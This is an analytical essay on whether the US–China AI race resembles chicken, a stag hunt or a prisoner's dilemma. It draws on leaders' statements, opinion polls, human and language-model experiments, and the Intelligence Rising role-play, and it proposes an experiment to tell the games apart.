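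Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On this point, Xinhua reports only Xi's general remark about human control. Neither account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, although Bessent had said that the summit would advance it. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

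An agreement on military decisions could make accidental war less likely without slowing AI development, and this could make racing more attractive. In the extended RAND model, an expected cost of 10 for a lone race and 40 for a mutual race produced a game of chicken, with a fear of −10. Suppose that 15 of the 40 came from the danger of accidental war between two racing states, and that the agreement removed this danger. Fear would then be 20 − (25 − 10), or 5, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The agreement would still be worth having because it would make a mutual race less dangerous, but a state that would have given way before would now race.

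Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the contest. He said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump told reporters on 20 November that the two countries could set up safeguards together, then said the United States was ahead and China second. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a professor of economics in Beijing, described the American aim as managing risks jointly while Washington keeps its technological advantage. If he is right, the United States prefers a less dangerous race to mutual restraint. That preference would make the game deadlock if it held even when restraint could be verified.

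### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Cruz's case against stopping depends on his claim that China is going at full speed. Rendall and colleagues dispute this in their October 2026 paper. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and say that, at least in public, China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that this story about China is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

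They think some of these people are sincere, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials do and would gain from policies that favour their industry. Official documents have also adopted the language of a race. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

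The words "in public" matter because a government planning to win by surprise would keep quiet about it. The paper's own footnotes cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Beijing's refusal to slow down is also evidence against the view that it is deliberately holding back, though a country can refuse to slow down without being in a hurry.

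Chip purchases are another clue to what China's government expects. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under licence. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within a few years would presumably buy as many as it could. But he adds that China is trying to build its own chip industry, which would make sense in a longer race against a country that can cut off supplies. The November export rule responded to Chinese companies renting advanced American chips abroad, so some of them evidently want more computing power than they can get at home. That could be ordinary commercial demand rather than a decision by the state.

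Estimates of the gap differ partly because they measure different things. Cruz's estimate of six months refers to AI development as a whole, while Bessent was talking about chips when he called China "probably many years behind". China could be close behind in models but much further behind in the hardware it would need to overtake the United States.

Some of the disagreement is also about what racing means. A country can compete hard to sell AI, use it in factories and make its own chips without sacrificing safety work to reach superintelligence first. Such a country is holding back, in the sense used here, if its pace still allows full safety work. American policy is not consistent with an all-out race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some H200 sales. The November rule tightened them, but Trump also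 suggested that month that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

Whether China is racing matters most if the United States has stag hunt preferences. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 30, racing became the better choice once the chance that the rival would race exceeded one in three. An American official who accepts Cruz's description would put the chance far above that, while one who accepts Rendall and colleagues' description might put it below. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. Cruz's claim could then become true because Americans acted on it.

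### What opinion polls can show

Polls often ask whether AI development should slow down without mentioning what a rival would do. Such a question can't distinguish most of these games, because people with any of the preferences except deadlock would rather have both countries hold back than have both race. Suppose that of 100 people, 40 have the preferences of a stag hunt, 20 of a prisoner's dilemma, 20 of chicken, 10 of harmony and 10 of deadlock. Ninety of them would rather have both countries hold back than have both race, but only the 30 with chicken or harmony preferences would want their own country to hold back if the rival raced.

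| Question | Number answering yes |
|---|---|
| Is it better for both countries to slow down than for both to race? | 90 |
| Should our country slow down if the rival has verifiably slowed down? | 50 |
| Should our country slow down even if the rival keeps racing? | 30 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that nine in ten of these people supported a slowdown, even though seven in ten would oppose one if the rival kept racing.

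The two American surveys discussed in connection with loss framing come closer to showing how the public ranks the outcomes. In GovAI's 2019 survey, supporting more military investment in AI is a little like ranking P above S (preferring to race if China races), and supporting cooperation with China is a little like ranking R above T (preferring to hold back if China holds back). Respondents who supported both may have the preferences of a stag hunt. But the survey questions did not specify what China would do, and military investment is only one part of a race.

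The 2026 poll by Change Research has the more surprising result. Taken literally, the majority who preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead rank S above P, which would put them in chicken or harmony. Cruz has the opposite ranking. The literal reading calls for caution because "might" take the lead is much milder than certain and permanent defeat, and stricter rules need not mean a pause. Some respondents may also have doubted that rules would slow American companies. A better question would ask people to assume that China will keep racing and will probably win if the United States slows down, and would state how much more dangerous a mutual race would be.

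For China, CBS News reports only the views of a few specialists. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, writes that the hidden danger of human extinction is "growing by the day". Wang says that many Chinese companies agree that AI needs regulation. But Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a coordinated slowdown is the right way to engage Chinese companies and the government. She suggests starting with shared cybersecurity practices and joint efforts to keep AI away from terrorists. None of these remarks shows whether the Chinese public or Chinese officials would accept second place to avoid a more dangerous race.

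## Experiments and simulated races

In an experiment, researchers can set what the rival will do and what each outcome is worth, details that poll questions and officials' speeches often leave out. Researchers can't run these experiments on actual governments, so the players in the simulated races have been paid volunteers, AI models and participants in role-playing exercises.

### Paid volunteers in a two-player race

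Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the task. They adapted the race from the evolutionary model of Han and colleagues. Participants played in pairs, as two companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

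Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. A player got 2.4 points for choosing Unsafe against Safe (T), 2 when both chose Unsafe (P), 1 when both chose Safe (R) and 0.6 for choosing Safe against Unsafe (S). Each round on its own was therefore a game of deadlock, since T > P > R > S.

The reason to choose Safe was that the winner could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything, including the prize. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Over a whole race, this risk could change which game the players faced. The table compares always choosing Unsafe with always choosing Safe, using the payoff formulas of Fernández Domingos and Han.

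| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones only if the maximum risk is above about 13 per cent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is between 13 and 51 per cent, but no group played in that range.

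Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. From the second round on, people facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, the same as those facing 60 per cent. People's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand with a choice of lotteries, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The group facing a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

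The clearest pattern, found in analyses not planned in advance, was that players tended to copy their rival. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so.

The effect in the paper's title is less certain. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. When the analysis does not separate players by the choices made in the previous round, position has no clear effect.

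Copying is expected in a stag hunt but not in chicken. However, the volunteers never played chicken, so their copying is not evidence against chicken as a model of an AI race.

### A setback that only the winner suffers

The design cannot produce chicken because, as in the model of Han and colleagues, a setback leaves the winner hardly worse off than the loser. In chicken, racing alone is worthwhile but joining a race is not. Here that would require the maximum risk to be both below 51 per cent and above 92 per cent, which is impossible.

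The loser also faces no risk of a setback, so in the 90 per cent group, a player whose rival always chose Unsafe could have done well by losing on purpose. Choosing Safe once and Unsafe from then on would have left the player half a step behind and earned about 16.6 points in an average race. Matching the rival in every round would have earned only 6.8.

A state that holds back in an AI race has no such protection, because it would suffer from its rival's catastrophe too. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would give way to a rival whose racing might still bring disaster on them. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they studied only private risk and that real safety failures can harm others.

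For the game to become chicken, participants would need to start with something valuable that a catastrophe could destroy. Letting one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings would not be enough. A player who always chose Safe against Unsafe would have only 5.4 points to lose, so giving way would protect almost nothing.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had large language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Humans chose it 56 per cent of the time, close to the 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

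These averages combine very different ways of playing. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. The first strategy is sensible in a deadlock, and the second in a stag hunt in which each player trusts the other. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the risk. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each race into eleven common patterns. People's play appeared in all eleven, but nearly all of Claude Opus 5's and Claude Sonnet 5's play fell into two.

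Pham and colleagues also steered the models by adding a sentence to the prompt that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own willingness to gamble had almost no relation to how they played.

Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. The larger models may do better, but a model that answers "Safe" may not have weighed the risks.

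### Models given chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing the two games. The test contains 1,535 short scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up deployment while a rival faces the same choice. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

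Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest from late 2025. A model's score is how often two copies of it reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. The table gives the scores of six models and the average for all 15.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
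| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% |

DeepSeek V3.2 almost always raced in the prisoner's dilemma and usually held back in chicken, as theory would suggest for a player trying to avoid the worst outcome, in which both sides race. Claude Opus 4.5 held back in both games. A rival that knew Claude would hold back even in the prisoner's dilemma could exploit this by racing.

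The scores for chicken are slightly inflated. In many of those scenarios, an outcome in which one side gives way has the same total payoff as mutual restraint, so it also counts as a success.

Wording mattered here too. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories, scores fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium, mutual racing, about 91 per cent of the time.

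Cobben and colleagues also tested ways to help six of the models cooperate. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the average score across all the games by 31 percentage points. But in chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 38 per cent when the players could sign contracts and 26 per cent when they could exchange messages. This happened because models told that the other side would swerve often went straight. A treaty between states playing chicken would have the same weakness.

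### Machine advisers are not governments

These results suggest that if a government asked an AI model whether to race, the answer could depend on which model it used and how an official worded the question. The advice might be very different if the official described the president as bold rather than careful. It might also be more aggressive if the official reduced the problem to a table of payoffs instead of explaining what was at stake.

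The models' choices are weak evidence of what governments prefer, because the scenarios in GT-HarmBench already specify how good or bad each outcome is for each side. A model that holds back in chicken has been told that a mutual race is the worst outcome. It does not have to judge whether a mutual AI race really would be worse than falling behind, which governments may disagree about.

Scores from a model playing itself may also make cooperation look easier than it would be between governments, which might consult different models. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, scores were about 6 percentage points lower on average, and the scores of the most cooperative models dropped the most.

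### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the race to build AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. The games took place between September 2020 and July 2024. There were usually 8 to 12 players, split into four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, the teams chose policies and research projects, some of them in secret, and a facilitator decided what happened.

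When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it themselves until late in the game. Companies usually sided with their own country's government. In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked to stop the leading one. Governments that tried to negotiate near the end usually failed to find terms that both sides accepted. When they reached a hasty agreement, one side often broke it, and the game could end in cyberattacks or military conflict. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on rigorous verification.

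The two-by-two games leave out an attack by the losing side. In Intelligence Rising, a player who was behind and could not win could sabotage a rival instead of racing or accepting second place. That player might have ranked a mutual race last, as in chicken, and still have preferred sabotage to giving way.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Frequent races in the game are therefore not independent evidence that real companies would race. The three facilitators who ran the games had also helped design the exercise and wrote the paper about it, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were already interested in AI risk, and 39 games included at least some players who worked in AI or AI governance or were training to do so. Real cabinets might be less worried about catastrophe, or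 less willing to spend time on it.

The rules also build in an assumption about how much danger a second racer adds. If several teams finish building the most advanced AI, each rolls dice separately to see whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system makes the ending bad for everyone. In the extended RAND model, separate risks like these rule out chicken unless racing makes each system more dangerous. The dice alone would not have that effect, though companies that neglected safety under pressure might have produced it.

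After years of running the game, the facilitators became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. Such an agreement would raise S, the payoff from holding back alone. A government that trusted the guarantee might prefer second place to a mutual race, which would change its ranking of outcomes from that of a prisoner's dilemma to that of chicken.

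### An experiment that could separate the games

None of these studies varied the danger from one racer separately from the danger from two. The table compares what each of them assumed.

| Study | Who chose | Who suffers if racing goes wrong | Danger from a second racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Paid volunteers | Only the winner or tied players | None for a player who holds back |
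| Pham and colleagues | AI models | Only the winner or tied players | None for a player who holds back |
| Cobben and colleagues | AI models | Depends on the story | Built into the ranking of outcomes |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Role-players | Everyone | A separate roll of the dice |

A simple experiment could do it. Suppose two participants each choose once between racing and holding back. If nothing goes wrong, both get 60 points when they make the same choice. When only one races, the racer gets 80 and the other gets 40. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing, including a participant who held back. Its probability is zero if neither races, p1 if one does and p2 if both do. The expected payoffs are:

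T = 80(1 − p1)

R = 60

P = 60(1 − p2)

S = 40(1 − p1)

Two values of p1 and two of p2 are enough to produce four games.

| p1 | p2 | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 72 | 60 | 42 | 36 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 60% | 72 | 60 | 24 | 36 | Chicken |
| 30% | 30% | 56 | 60 | 42 | 28 | Stag hunt |
| 30% | 60% | 56 | 60 | 24 | 28 | Harmony |

A participant's decision to race would be hard to interpret, because they might expect the other to race too or to give way. To avoid this, one participant in each pair could choose outright while the other stated in advance how they would reply to each choice. Each reply would then show what a person does when sure of the rival's move.

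The most important comparison is between the first two rows, where only p2 changes. Participants who follow the expected payoffs should race against a restrained rival in both groups. Against a racing rival, they should race when p2 is 30 per cent and hold back when it is 60 per cent. If they still raced at 60 per cent, that would suggest that people dislike falling behind more than the points alone can explain.

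Participants' attitudes to risk could make the results harder to interpret. Against a restrained rival, holding back earns 60 points for certain, while racing offers a 90 per cent chance of 80. A cautious participant might refuse that gamble, and so treat the prisoner's dilemma as a stag hunt. Researchers could reduce this problem by making each point worth a 1 per cent chance of winning one fixed prize. In theory, even a cautious participant would then choose the option that earns the most points on average.

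The same design could test loss framing. Researchers could tell some participants that they already held 60 points and might lose 20 by falling behind, and tell others that they would gain 40 by finishing second.

Participants in this experiment would know p1 and p2, which no government does. In a second version, researchers could describe an AI race to officials without giving probabilities. Each official would estimate the danger from one racer and from two, then say how to respond to a rival that would not stop. Some might race because they thought a second racer added little danger. Others might think it added a lot but race anyway because they could not accept second place. New evidence about the risks might change the minds of the first group, but the second would probably need a guarantee about what would happen to the loser.
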